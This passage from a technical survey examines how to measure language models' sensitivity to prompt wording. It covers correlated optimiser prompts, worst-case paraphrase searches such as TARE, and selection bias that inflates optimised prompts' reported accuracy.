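A run's prompts also descend from one another, so their accuracies tend to be alike. Suppose that accuracies have a standard deviation of σ over all the prompts that many separate runs would produce, and that two prompts from the same run have an average correlation of r. The variance of the mean accuracy of n prompts from one run is then

```
(σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1) × r]
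```

With m independent prompts, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the *effective number* of prompts:

```
effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]
```

Twenty prompts with a correlation of 0.5 give 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9. They pin down the mean about as well as two unrelated prompts would. The table shows why a longer run is little help:

| Correlation r | 20 prompts | 200 prompts | 1,600 prompts |
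|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 200 | 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, so even at a correlation of 0.1, a full OPRO run of 1,600 prompts is equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones. At the same correlation, several short runs have a much higher effective number than one long run. Four separate runs of five prompts, again with a correlation of 0.5 within each run, have an effective number of 20 / 3, or 6.7.

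Correlation also reduces the spread within a run, where the expected variance is σ² × (1 − r). If accuracies really vary with a standard deviation of 6 points and r is 0.5, the standard deviation within a single run will typically be about 4.2 points. The standard error of the run's mean is 4.3 points, but a tester who treated the 20 prompts as independent would calculate 1.3, or less if they used the run's own standard deviation.

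The figure of 0.5 is only an illustration. A tester can estimate r by comparing the variation within runs with the variation between them. This requires several runs from different seed prompts, preferably with different optimiser models, because a single run gives no information about how much runs differ.

The correlation probably varies a good deal between tasks. Using all the distinct prompts from their benchmark runs, Zhu and colleagues measured how quickly the correlation between prompts' accuracies fades as the prompts grow further apart in meaning. On FiNER, which involves labelling items in financial text, the correlation extended over about four times the distance it did on two other tasks, writing financial formulas and operating everyday apps. Equally similar prompts would therefore have a larger r on FiNER.

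Similar prompts can score differently even on the same task. *Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (2024) mapped an optimiser's prompts for sarcasm detection and found that neighbouring prompts usually scored alike, but that small changes sometimes moved the score a lot. The spread in scores among OPRO's "together" and "step by step" sentences also shows that r can be well below 1 for similar texts.

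Other work suggests that repeated rewriting by language models tends to reduce variety. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote computer programs, and the programs usually converged under most models and prompts. Convergence was stronger with smaller models and those without reasoning abilities. The paper leaves open how selection interacts with this convergence, and prompts may behave differently from programs. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports the same problem in an evolutionary search over prompts, where most of the population eventually becomes alike and further changes rarely help.

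The search rule also affects how varied the prompts are. In *EvoPrompt*, the differential-evolution version produced longer prompts than the genetic version, with more variation in length, and kept introducing more new words in later rounds. This doesn't establish that the accuracies of its prompts are less correlated, but differential evolution is probably the better of the two for a tester who wants variety.

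A large effective number of prompts can't correct a biased sample. A thousand unrelated prompts, all chosen for high scores, would give a very precise estimate of the average score, but the estimate would be too high.

### Prompts that no user would write

Some optimiser prompts are strange. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) first asked whether encouraging phrases such as "This will be fun!" help a model with GSM8K problems. They combined five openers, three task descriptions and four closers into 60 handwritten *system messages* (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's question). They tested these on Mistral-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama2-70B with 10, 25, 50 and 100 questions, then had each model write its own prompt using DSPy's optimisers.

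The best-known result, from Llama2-70B with 50 questions, used a system message in the style of *Star Trek*. It told the model to "plot a course through this turbulence", and the answer began as a captain's log entry. Few people would ask for help with arithmetic this way.

The table gives each optimised prompt's accuracy on the questions used for tuning, then its accuracy on the same number of separate evaluation questions. In all of these runs, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

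| Model | 10 questions | 25 questions | 50 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60% → 20% | 52% → 24% | 50% → 34% | 43% → 39% |
| Llama2-13B | 50% → 50% | 48% → 44% | 48% → 38% | 40% → 46% |
| Llama2-70B | 50% → 40% | 60% → 64% | 66% → 52% | 61% → 60% |

The *Star Trek* prompt scored 66% in tuning (bottom row), the highest of any optimised prompt, but 52% on new questions. Each set had only 50 questions, so the difference has a standard error of about 10 points and could be due to chance. Mistral-7B's 40-point fall with 10 questions amounts to only four problems.

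Battle and Gollapudi conclude that the optimised prompts perform and generalise better than the handwritten ones, but their experiment doesn't settle which kind is better. In all 12 comparisons, the optimised prompt beat the best handwritten one on the tuning questions but did no better on the evaluation questions. On Llama2-70B with 100 evaluation questions, the optimised prompt scored 60%, below all 60 handwritten prompts, which scored between 62% and 70%. On the tuning questions, however, it scored 61% and the best handwritten prompt only 39%, a gap too large for tuning alone to explain.

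The captain's log prompt does show that a search can settle on wording with no counterpart in real use. A model's performance on such a prompt may therefore not predict how reliably it handles ordinary requests. OPRO and TextGrad do write readable English. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) studied a different kind of machine-made prompt, which looks like gibberish and consists mostly of punctuation and rare nouns. Models' internal activity differed clearly between these prompts and natural language, so findings about them shouldn't be applied to OPRO's prompts without separate evidence.

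Optimiser prompts differ from ordinary prompts more often in length than in eccentricity. In *ESPO*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on seven benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that its prompts averaged 1,878 characters, compared with 214 for the seed prompts. On HotpotQA the prompt grew from 89 characters to 2,845. A developer might well write a system message of that length for a product, but hardly anyone would type that much to ask a single question. Whether such prompts are typical therefore depends on which users the test is meant to represent.

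The choice of optimiser also changes the sample. According to *Select Smarter, Not More* (2026), OPRO's best prompts for mathematics tasks specified what to extract, how to reason and how to format the answer, while EvoPrompt ended up with phrases like "Let's solve the problem." Yang and colleagues earlier found that EvoPrompt lowered accuracy on GSM8K when it started from two generic instructions, and they attributed this to its lack of example questions. EvoPrompt's weak prompts may be closer to what a casual user would type.

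### Why include them at all

Tests built on paraphrases have the opposite weakness, because they stay near the original. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 models using only synonyms and changes of grammar, such as turning active sentences into passive ones. These edits keep the meaning under tight control, but neither kind would turn "Let's solve the problem." into "Let's do the math!", a change that raised PaLM 2-L's GSM8K accuracy by more than 15 points. *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust* (2024) similarly observed that simple repeated rewriting left prompts very close to the manual instruction. Optimisers produce prompts further from the original, but a tester then has to check that they still set the same task.

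Optimised prompts also help to show what a model can do when prompted well. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend measuring this maximum for developers who can fix their wording in advance. Comparing it with the average for ordinary wording gives a measure of robustness. If the best prompt reaches 80% on fresh questions and typical users get 60%, users lose 20 points by not knowing what to write. An optimiser's best result is a lower bound on the true maximum, since a longer or luckier search might find a better prompt.

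The distinction between the two averages matters less for a company that runs an optimised prompt in its product, because that is the wording it uses. The company needs to know how the model behaves with small variations on that prompt.

The early and rejected candidates are the most useful part of a run for finding weaknesses. On OPRO's task of working out when someone could have visited a place, text-bison scored 64% on the optimisation set with an empty prompt. At step 2, the optimiser model wrote a sensible description of the method, and the score fell to 42%. The set had about 50 questions, so chance could explain some of that drop, though probably not all of it. A person could easily have written the same instruction in good faith.

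The quality of the early candidates depends on the seed prompt, which the experimenter chooses. Liu and colleagues deliberately began with weak seeds, including one that told the model to refuse to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 31.1% with these seeds and 70.9% after GEPA had rewritten them. Including such seeds in a sensitivity test would produce a large spread in scores, mostly because the instructions are bad or contradictory. Keeping the whole trajectory reduces the bias towards successful prompts, but the resulting mix still depends on how the search was run and is not an estimate of what users write.

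### Do the final prompts flatter newer models?

Optimisers' winning prompts would overstate the performance that users get if selection always worked, but a study of Claude Haiku 4.5 casts doubt on whether it does. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six optimisation methods, including OPRO, APE and EvoPrompt, three times each on four tasks. Each run tried about 100 candidate prompts on 20 training questions, and the researchers tested its final prompt on 100 held-out questions. Of the 72 final prompts, 49% scored below the *zero-shot* prompt, an untuned instruction without worked examples.

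| Task | Zero-shot score | Scores of the six methods | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback-Bench | 82.4 | 81.4 to 83.5 | −0.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | 68.0 | 69.3 to 74.8 | +4.8 |
| WildBench | 68.9 | 65.1 to 69.6 | −0.8 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 76.0 | 74.7 to 76.6 | −0.2 |

On three of the tasks, the tuned prompts didn't make the model look better at all. Both conditions that shrink the selection term seem to apply. With 20 training questions, the scores are too noisy for a search to pick good prompts reliably. The zero-shot answers to these tasks were also already in a suitable form, so a better prompt may have had little to improve.

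The exception is HelpSteer2, where all six methods beat the zero-shot prompt. The task is to evaluate against a structured rubric and output the result as JSON. Haiku could do this but wrote ordinary prose unless the prompt told it otherwise, and every method that reached about 74 points had found a prompt that specified the format. The gain is real, but because it comes from specifying the output format, it is weak evidence of sensitivity to wording alone.

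The coin-flip comparison exaggerates how random the outcome is. It counts 72 runs as separate trials, but the 18 runs on each task share a zero-shot score and a set of test questions, so the effective number of trials is smaller. It also counts a loss of 0.1 points the same as a gain of 6.8. Knowing the task would make the outcome considerably easier to predict. If every HelpSteer2 run succeeded, about 65% of the runs on the other three tasks failed.

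The pattern changed with the scorer model. On Amazon's Nova Lite, only one of the six methods beat zero-shot prompting on HelpSteer2, while four did on Feedback-Bench. Across all tasks, 14 of the 24 average scores were below zero-shot. A tester can't assume that prompts which raise one model's scores will also raise another's.

Zhang and colleagues suggest writing 10 to 20 candidate prompts before optimising, running them on 20 held-out questions, and going ahead only if the best one beats zero-shot by more than 2 points. This quick check correctly separated the one successful task from the three failures on Haiku, but it is unlikely to be as reliable elsewhere. On right-or-wrong questions, a score from 20 questions has a standard error of up to 11 points, so the best of 20 equally good prompts would usually pass by luck.

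With more data, optimisers can still produce a large gain on a recent model. Zhu and colleagues tuned prompts for DeepSeek-V3.1 using between 90 and 1,000 training examples and separate validation questions. On held-out tests, their SAGE method raised accuracy from 67.5% to 86.5% on the financial formulas, from 70.7% to 76.5% on FiNER and from 63.7% to 79.2% on AppWorld, the test of operating apps. GEPA gained only 1 to 4 points on the same tasks. The coin-flip result is therefore a good reason for caution about small optimisation sets, but it doesn't generalise to all models of 2026.

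The simple control program that Chen tested against GEPA suggests that selection may produce much of this effect without an elaborate search. But the program's gain over the unoptimised prompt combines the two terms in the earlier formula, so some of it may come from the model writing better prompts than the original before any selection. Separating the two terms would require the average score of all the candidates, including those not selected, on a common set of new questions.

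Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to an unselected sample. They used systems in which one language-model call passes its output to another, and generated 10 prompts for each call, varying the strategy, tone and structure. They ran all 100 combinations on 30 questions, for three tasks and two scorer models. Question difficulty explained 19% to 91% of the variance in scores, while the choice of prompt for either call explained less than 1%.

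These small percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because wording can shift an average score by several points even when it barely helps predict any single answer. In the programming task with Haiku, the first call's prompts accounted for 0.6% of the variance. If programs simply pass or fail and about half of them pass, this corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 4 percentage points between prompts (√0.006 × 50), some of it due to chance.

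None of these experiments compares optimised prompts with the average for users' prompts. The zero-shot prompt is a single wording by researchers who know the task, and it may be better or worse than what most people would write. An optimiser's collection that scores no higher than that prompt may therefore still be unrepresentative.

### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to compare samples of optimiser prompts, human prompts and ordinary paraphrases to check whether they lead to the same conclusion about a model's robustness, though several come close.

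Battle and Gollapudi ran handwritten and optimised prompts on the same questions, but they used only one optimised prompt per setting, which is too few to measure a spread. *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting* (2024) started from instructions that already contained changes to characters, words or meaning. It compared a model's accuracy with these instructions, with plain paraphrases of them, and with paraphrases selected by a search for wording that was predictable to the model. The searched paraphrases gave higher accuracy than the plain ones for every kind of change, so a test built from them could report a higher average. But the experiment tested whether rewriting an altered instruction improves accuracy, not which set of prompts best predicts a model's performance with real users. *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust* doesn't address that question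 either, because it examines how well optimised prompts work after they are altered.

Some large collections of prompt variants include no optimiser prompts for comparison. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 132,000 variants with five rewriting strategies, instructing it to leave the task and any worked examples unchanged. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) makes stability under rewording part of the optimiser's objective. Prompts from such a search would be an even less typical sample, because the search would favour wordings that can be changed slightly without much effect on the model's behaviour.

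Without a direct comparison, nobody can say how large the bias is for current models or give a standard correction for it. Results from PaLM 2-L suggest it can reach 18 points in the mean, while the three flat tasks on Haiku suggest it can be close to zero.

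## Searching on purpose for wordings that fail

A tester can reverse an optimiser's search so that it favours prompts that fail. With OPRO, for example, the tester could put the 20 lowest-scoring instructions found so far into the meta-prompt and ask for one that scores even lower. With TextGrad, the critic could identify the phrases most likely to mislead the scorer model, and the next rewrite could use more of them.

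A reversed search needs a strict limit on meaning. Otherwise it would soon arrive at "Give a wrong answer", which lowers the score but reveals nothing about robustness. Each candidate therefore has to pass the equivalence checks for paraphrases before its score counts. If N(p) is the set of prompts that mean the same as p, and a(q) is the model's accuracy with prompt q, then:

```
worst-case accuracy  = lowest a(q) among all q in N(p)
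fall under rewording = a(p) − worst-case accuracy
```

Worst-case accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy most users get. A model could average 90% over a hundred wordings and still score 20% with one of them. But a developer about to build one fixed wording into a product would want to know that such wordings exist.

### The worst of eleven wordings

*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measures how much ordinary rewording can lower a model's performance. The researchers took about 100 everyday requests from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, and had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each. People then checked every paraphrase and corrected any that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural.

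The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compared each response with one of its own and estimated the probability that the tested model's was better, so a score of 50 means the two are equally good. For each request, the researchers found the lowest, mean and highest of the 11 scores, then averaged each figure over all requests.

| Model | Original wording | Worst | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 16.3 | 4.4 | 15.3 | 36.6 |
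| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 17.5 | 5.4 | 20.0 | 39.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.6 | 4.2 | 21.8 | 45.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 25.6 | 5.4 | 19.5 | 43.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 27.5 | 4.8 | 24.0 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 29.6 | 8.7 | 31.0 | 62.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.2 | 9.4 | 29.2 | 54.9 |

Llama 2 70B was about as good as GPT-4 Turbo with the best wording of each request, but almost always lost to it with the worst. In one example, Llama 2 7B had to classify an email as spam or legitimate from its subject line, "Dermatologists don't like her!" Under the original wording, it correctly flagged the email as likely spam and scored 0.99. Under a paraphrase that asked it to "examine the email topic", it classified the email as legitimate and scored 0.0005.

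Cao and colleagues chose the worst wording separately for each request, so these gaps are not comparable to the spread between task prompts on a benchmark. If a model gets one half of a test right with one prompt and the other half right with another, its accuracy is 50% with either prompt, but choosing the worse prompt for each question gives 0%. The average of each question's lowest score can never be higher than the lowest average for a single prompt, and it is often much lower.

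Chance also widens the gaps. The study reports no repeated runs of the same wording, so some of the lowest scores may come from an unlucky response or judgement. Running one wording 11 times would also produce a gap, though probably a smaller one.

Cao and colleagues also conclude that larger models are no more robust, since the standard deviation across wordings was 13.3 points for Llama 2 7B and 15.6 for the 70B version. The comparison is slightly biased against the larger model because scores can't go below zero, so a model with a low average has less room to vary.

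### Why a fixed list of hard prompts transfers badly

Different models rarely have the same worst wording, so a tester cannot count on finding hard wordings once and reusing them. The three Llama 2 models shared a worst wording on 2% of requests, only slightly above the 0.8% expected if each model's worst wording were drawn at random from 11. The two Gemma models shared one on 13% of requests, compared with 9% expected by chance. Across all seven models, the overlap was close to zero.

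Cao and colleagues also compared the full rankings of the wordings, using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. They describe the agreement within the Llama family as moderate. However, W is not zero for unrelated rankings. Its expected value is 1 divided by the number of models, so it looks higher when there are fewer of them. Converting W to an average correlation between pairs of models removes this effect:

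| Models compared | Kendall's W | W expected by chance | Average correlation between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama 2 models | 0.443 | 0.333 | 0.16 |
| Two Gemma models | 0.548 | 0.500 | 0.10 |
| Llama, Gemma and Mistral at 7B | 0.401 | 0.333 | 0.10 |
| All seven | 0.238 | 0.143 | 0.11 |

Models from the same family agree on how wordings rank barely more than unrelated models do. At a correlation of 0.16, the wording that ranks last of 11 on one Llama model would rank about seventh on another on average, compared with sixth by chance.

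Some of this disagreement could be noise, since a wording that came last on one model by chance would not be expected to come last on another. Either way, wordings that failed on one model are a poor test of the next, so testers have to search again for each model.

It also seems hard to predict which wordings will fail. Cao and colleagues tried perplexity, a measure of how improbable the prompt's text is under the model. For about 45% of requests, it had little or no correlation with the score, and in the rest the correlation was positive about as often as negative. A small network trained on the model's internal activity did little better than guessing. When asked to choose between the best and worst wordings of a request, Llama 2 70B picked the better one 59% of the time, and the three other models tested were close to 50%.

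Having each Llama model reword the requests to suit itself lowered its mean score by 10 to 14 points. A voting method, which averages the model's next-word probabilities over all 11 wordings to produce a single response, worked better. Llama 2 70B scored 31.4 this way, slightly above its usual mean, but the 13B model scored 17.3, well below its own. Voting removes the dependence on wording by design, but it takes several times as much computation and doesn't guarantee a good response.

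### How TARE finds and repairs a weak prompt

TARE (Textual Sharpness-Aware Evolving) makes worst-case search part of an optimiser. In *Beyond Magic Words*, Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025; ICLR 2026) call a prompt *sharp* if small changes of wording make its score collapse. The idea comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a method of training neural networks that looks for settings whose close neighbours also work well.

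Let L(p) be the loss with prompt p, such as the share of wrong answers. The two kinds of optimiser have different aims:

```
ordinary optimiser:  find the p with the smallest L(p)

TARE:                find the p with the smallest
                     [largest L(q) among all q in N(p)]
```

Suppose prompt A scores 90% but its worst paraphrase scores 60%, while prompt B scores 87% and its worst paraphrase scores 84%. An ordinary optimiser would choose A, but TARE would choose B.

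Wan and colleagues explain the method with a counting prompt. It gives the model the role of "a helpful counting assistant", sets the task of counting objects, and tells it to think step by step and then give only the final number. One iteration has five steps:

1. **Sample paraphrases.** A generator model writes three close variants of the prompt. One changes "helpful" to "supportive" and "count" to "tally". Another tells the model to "reflect on each step". All three keep the role, task, method and output rule.
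2. **Choose the worst.** The scorer model answers three training questions under each variant, and the program picks the variant with the highest loss.
3. **Repair the prompt.** The optimiser model receives the current prompt, its worst variant, both losses and written criticism of the worst variant's answers. It then rewrites the current prompt to prevent the failure.
4. **Test the repair.** The generator writes three new variants of the current prompt and three of the rewrite. The program keeps whichever prompt has the better worst result.
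5. **Validate.** The program accepts the change only if the new worst variant also beats the old one on separate validation questions.

TARE bases its criticism on answers from the prompt's weakest paraphrase, whereas TextGrad uses answers from the prompt itself. TARE can therefore fix a weakness before it affects the prompt in use.

The generator is instructed to write variants that might perform worse, which is what a stress test needs. It is also instructed to make small changes that keep the core intent, but with no numerical limit on how far a variant can differ from the original. In one of the paper's examples, the variant drops "Think step by step", so a lower score could come from the missing strategy and not from the wording. A tester would therefore need to check separately that the variants are equivalent to the original before using them.

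Repairing a fragile prompt can also give the model a strategy. Wan and colleagues suggest that "Count the items below" might be fragile, and that "List the items one by one and count them" would be more stable. The change would help a developer, but it makes the task easier without making the model less sensitive to the original wording.

A variant called ATARE divides the prompt into output rules, methods and style. It changes the rules least and the style most, because even a slight change to an output rule can make the answer unreadable to the marking program. This helps keep the task the same, but for a tester it means the search makes the smallest changes to the part of the prompt where rewording does the most damage.

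### What TARE's results measure

Wan and colleagues tested the methods on four tasks with five scorer models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, two versions of Gemini 1.5 and two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. The table gives average accuracy across the five scorers when GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, criticism and rewrites.

| Task | Step-by-step prompt | TextGrad | TARE | ATARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 84.0% | 87.9% | 90.4% | 91.3% |
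| Working out when someone was free | 87.4% | 88.7% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 75.0% | 78.0% | 81.4% | 84.6% |
| GSM8K | 84.2% | 86.1% | 87.3% | 87.0% |

The researchers repeated the experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of GPT-4o. Over both sets of runs, TARE beat TextGrad in 36 of 40 comparisons and tied in the other four, with an average gain of 2.6 points. ATARE had the same record, with an average gain of 3.6 points. All the tasks except GSM8K had only 100 test questions, so many of the individual gaps could be due to chance. The consistent direction of the results is more convincing, though the 40 comparisons are not independent because they share test questions.

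The methods had the same number of iterations and the same batch size, but TARE does more testing, since it scores nine paraphrases on each batch in addition to its validation runs. Some of its advantage may come from having more chances to reject a bad rewrite.

More importantly for robustness, these figures measure only the accuracy of the finished prompts. The paper doesn't report how far accuracy falls when someone rewords them, even in the appendices, which cover the size of the search, a version of the method for correcting solutions, and the prompts that run the system. Wan and colleagues conclude that TARE preserves accuracy under paraphrasing, but the published results show only that it produces more accurate prompts.

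A simple, direct test would be to take the finished TextGrad and TARE prompts, have a different model write 50 paraphrases of each, remove any that change the task, and run the rest on the held-out test questions. If TARE works as intended, its prompts should lose less accuracy than TextGrad's. The paraphrases need to come from a different model because TARE's prompts may be robust only to the kinds of phrasing its own generator tends to produce.

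### Why three paraphrases miss the worst case

The true worst case is the lowest score over every prompt in the neighbourhood. A sample can at best include that prompt, so the sample's true minimum is never lower and is usually higher. Cao and colleagues show the size of the effect for Llama 2 70B by averaging over every possible selection from their 11 wordings:

| Wordings tried | Average lowest score | Average gap between best and worst |
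|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 16.3 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 24.5 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 33.6 |
| 8 | 11.2 | 41.0 |
| 11 | 9.4 | 45.5 |

Testing three wordings uncovers only about half of the gap that testing 11 does. The eleventh wording still lowered the lowest score by about half a point, so 11 is unlikely to be enough either.

Rare failures are especially easy to miss. If a share f of all valid paraphrases causes a serious failure, then n random paraphrases include at least one of them with probability

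```
1 − (1 − f)^n
```

| Share of paraphrases that fail | Chance that three include one | Number needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 14 |
| 10% | 27% | 29 |
| 5% | 14% | 59 |
| 1% | 3% | 299 |

A generator that looks for weak wordings should find more of them than random sampling does, but the advantage may be small because nobody can reliably predict which wordings are weak. Wan and colleagues found that sampling eight paraphrases instead of three barely changed the accuracy of TARE's finished prompts. Three may therefore be enough to guide an optimiser, but the result doesn't show that three are enough to find the worst case.

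Small batches cause an error in the opposite direction. Suppose three paraphrases all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the program tests each on three questions. If the errors were independent, the lowest of the three scores would average 61%, which is 19 points too low by chance alone. In practice the program tests the paraphrases on the same questions, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

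A tester can correct for this by choosing the worst paraphrase on one set of questions and measuring its accuracy on another. The second score is a fair estimate for that paraphrase but an optimistic estimate of the worst case, because a worse wording may exist outside the sample. A report should therefore say, for example, "the worst of 60 paraphrases scored 71%" rather than "worst-case accuracy is 71%".

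### When the input changes instead

A prompt usually combines an instruction with an input, such as a film review to classify. TARE rewords only the instruction. Cao and colleagues reworded whole requests, which often mix the two. *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust* keeps the instruction fixed and changes only the input.

Its benchmark, PertBench, covers six classification datasets, one text simplification dataset and one summarisation dataset. A language model, told to hurt performance while keeping the meaning, makes nine kinds of change to the inputs, including typos, stray characters, synonyms and rewritten sentences. PertBench therefore tests how well an instruction works on untidy inputs, not how a model responds to a reworded instruction.

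The paper also introduces an optimiser, PGO (Pseudo Gradient Optimization), in which a language model compares original and altered inputs, describes the differences, and rewrites the prompt to deal with them. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on original inputs, then on altered ones.

| Task | Handwritten prompt | PGO | EvoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reviews | 86.3% → 83.0% | 86.8% → 83.5% | 84.5% → 82.6% |
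| Film reviews, five grades | 41.5% → 41.6% | 44.5% → 42.5% | 2.3% → 3.7% |
| Types of question | 63.3% → 59.2% | 65.3% → 61.1% | 2.0% → 1.6% |

PGO's prompts had the highest accuracy throughout, but they lost at least as much accuracy as the handwritten ones when the inputs changed, so PGO seems to have improved accuracy without improving robustness.

The EvoPrompt prompts that scored near zero on altered inputs did just as badly on the originals. The researchers trace the failure on question types to a confused prompt that leaves out some of the six permitted labels. That prompt came from a search using a much smaller model, Alpaca-7B. On customer reviews, where EvoPrompt's prompt was sound, it lost less accuracy than the handwritten one. These results don't support the paper's suggestion that automatic prompts are especially fragile.

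Changing the input can also change the right answer. On a five-grade scale, a synonym may turn a "good" review into a "great" one. The altered film reviews on that scale were on average about 80% similar in meaning to the originals, the lowest figure of the eight datasets. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be correct grades for reviews whose meaning has changed.

### Letting a model write its own test

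*SelfPrompt* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has each model write the inputs for its own test. It starts with simple factual statements, such as "Alan Turing works in the field of logic", and the program makes some of them false by swapping a name or a relationship. The model has to label each statement as true or identify the kind of error. It then tries to rewrite the statement so that the meaning stays the same but the model itself chooses the wrong label. A filter removes rewrites that read badly or stray too far from the original.

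Accuracy fell in 45 of 48 combinations of four small Gemma 2 and Phi-3 models, three sources of facts and four ways of writing the test. The average change was a loss of 3.3 points, and the largest loss was 10.2.

Self-testing needs no hand-labelled test set, and it fits the evidence that each model has its own weak wordings. But a model that is poor at writing misleading paraphrases produces an easy test and may look robust as a result. The filter makes the rewrites more alike in fluency and in similarity to the original, but not in difficulty.

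TARE avoids this problem by using one strong model to write the paraphrases for every scorer model, and using each scorer model's own errors to determine which paraphrase counts as the worst.

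## Overfitting when the tuning questions also give the score

An optimiser chooses its best prompt by its score on some set of questions. Anyone who then reports that score as the prompt's accuracy will usually report too high a figure, for one or more of these reasons:

| Cause | What happens | Would new questions expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in selection | Out of many similar prompts, the program keeps the one that happens to suit these questions | Yes |
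| Details in the prompt | The optimiser model writes facts or answers from the questions into the prompt | Yes, if they cover different topics |
| Flawed marking | The prompt gets the model to write whatever the marking program accepts | No, if the same program marks them |

Luck and copied details both cause *overfitting*, a gain on the tuning questions that doesn't carry over to new ones. A gain from flawed marking is harder to spot because it also appears on new questions that the same program marks.

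### The luckiest of 1,600 prompts

OPRO's GSM8K run scored each instruction on about 261 questions. If an instruction's true accuracy is 70%, the standard error of its score is

```
√(0.7 × 0.3 / 261) = 0.028, or 2.8 points
```

Suppose that all 1,600 instructions in a full run have a true accuracy of 70%, and that their errors are independent. The highest of 1,600 values from a bell curve is on average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring instruction would therefore score nearly 80%, 9 to 10 points above its true accuracy, and the lowest would score about 60%. A tester would see a spread of 19 points even though the wording has no effect on the model's true accuracy.

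A common shortcut replaces the 3.4 with √(2 ln K), where K is the number of candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out that this works only when K is large. For four candidates, it gives 1.67 instead of the correct 1.03. Even for 1,600 candidates, it gives 3.84, which would raise the estimate to almost 11 points.

The independence assumption is also wrong for real runs, because every instruction answers the same questions. If those questions happen to be easy, all the scores are too high by a similar amount, and this shared error can't help one instruction beat another. Selection can exploit only the questions that some instructions get right and others get wrong. If two equally accurate instructions typically differ on a share d of the N questions, the standard deviation that matters is √(d / 2N):

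| Questions on which two instructions differ | Standard deviation | Winner's score too high by | Spread from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% (independent) | 2.8 points | 9.6 points | 19 points |
| 20% | 2.0 points | 6.6 points | 13 points |
| 10% | 1.4 points | 4.7 points | 9 points |

Near-copies reduce the effect further because they give the search fewer separate chances, but they have to be very common to make much difference. With 200 independent instructions instead of 1,600, the winner's score would still be nearly 8 points too high.

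The instructions in a real run also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. In Hu and Tang's model, that part is s² / (s² + e²) of the lead, where s is the standard deviation of the instructions' true accuracies and e is the standard deviation of the luck specific to each instruction. If s is 3 points and e is 2.8, the highest-scoring of 1,600 instructions would appear about 14 points better than the average one, and just over half of that lead would be real.

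Hu and Tang measured the bias by having small Qwen2.5 models rewrite their own instructions for GSM8K and for classifying short texts. In each round the model wrote four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of tuning questions. In a preregistered study, the final score on the tuning questions was higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions, by 13 to 20 points with 16 tuning questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

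The second figure is the better guide to OPRO's GSM8K run, which used a set of almost the same size. Hu and Tang's loops tried about 80 rewrites at most. If the errors had been independent, that many rewrites at 70% accuracy would have produced a bias of about 7 points, so shared questions and similar prompts seem to remove a good part of the bias. OPRO tries 20 times as many candidates, so its bias could be somewhat larger than 5 points, but 9 or 10 looks too high.

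Testing one rewrite at a time, as TextGrad does, doesn't avoid the problem. If a rewrite lowers accuracy by 2 points and the validation set measures the change with a standard error of 2 points, the program will accept the rewrite about 16% of the time. When it does, the rewrite will on average appear to raise accuracy by about a point. A log of accepted changes can therefore show steady progress while the prompt gets worse.

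### OPRO's own analysis

OPRO has no validation set by default, and Yang and colleagues report that accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher on the training questions than on the test questions. These gaps come from BIG-Bench Hard, where each training set had only about 50 questions. With sets that small, the best of 1,600 equally good prompts would score 15 points above its true accuracy, even if any two prompts got different results on only 20% of the questions. Luck alone could therefore explain most of the gaps. On GSM8K, with five times as many training questions, the prompt "Let's do the math!" scored only 2 points lower on the test questions.

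They argue that overfitting does little harm if it affects all the candidates about equally, because the prompt with the highest training score will still be among the best. To test this, they split the examples for two runs into equal training, validation and test sets, and measured validation accuracy every three steps. It rose and fell with training accuracy.

This is decent evidence that OPRO's later prompts are better than its earlier ones, but weaker evidence that the top-scoring prompt is the best. The curves average over three runs, which removes much of the luck that decides which prompt scores highest. The training scores can also be inaccurate even if they rank the prompts correctly. They may be good enough for choosing a prompt, but a tester who wants to know that prompt's accuracy, or the spread across prompts, has to score the prompts again.

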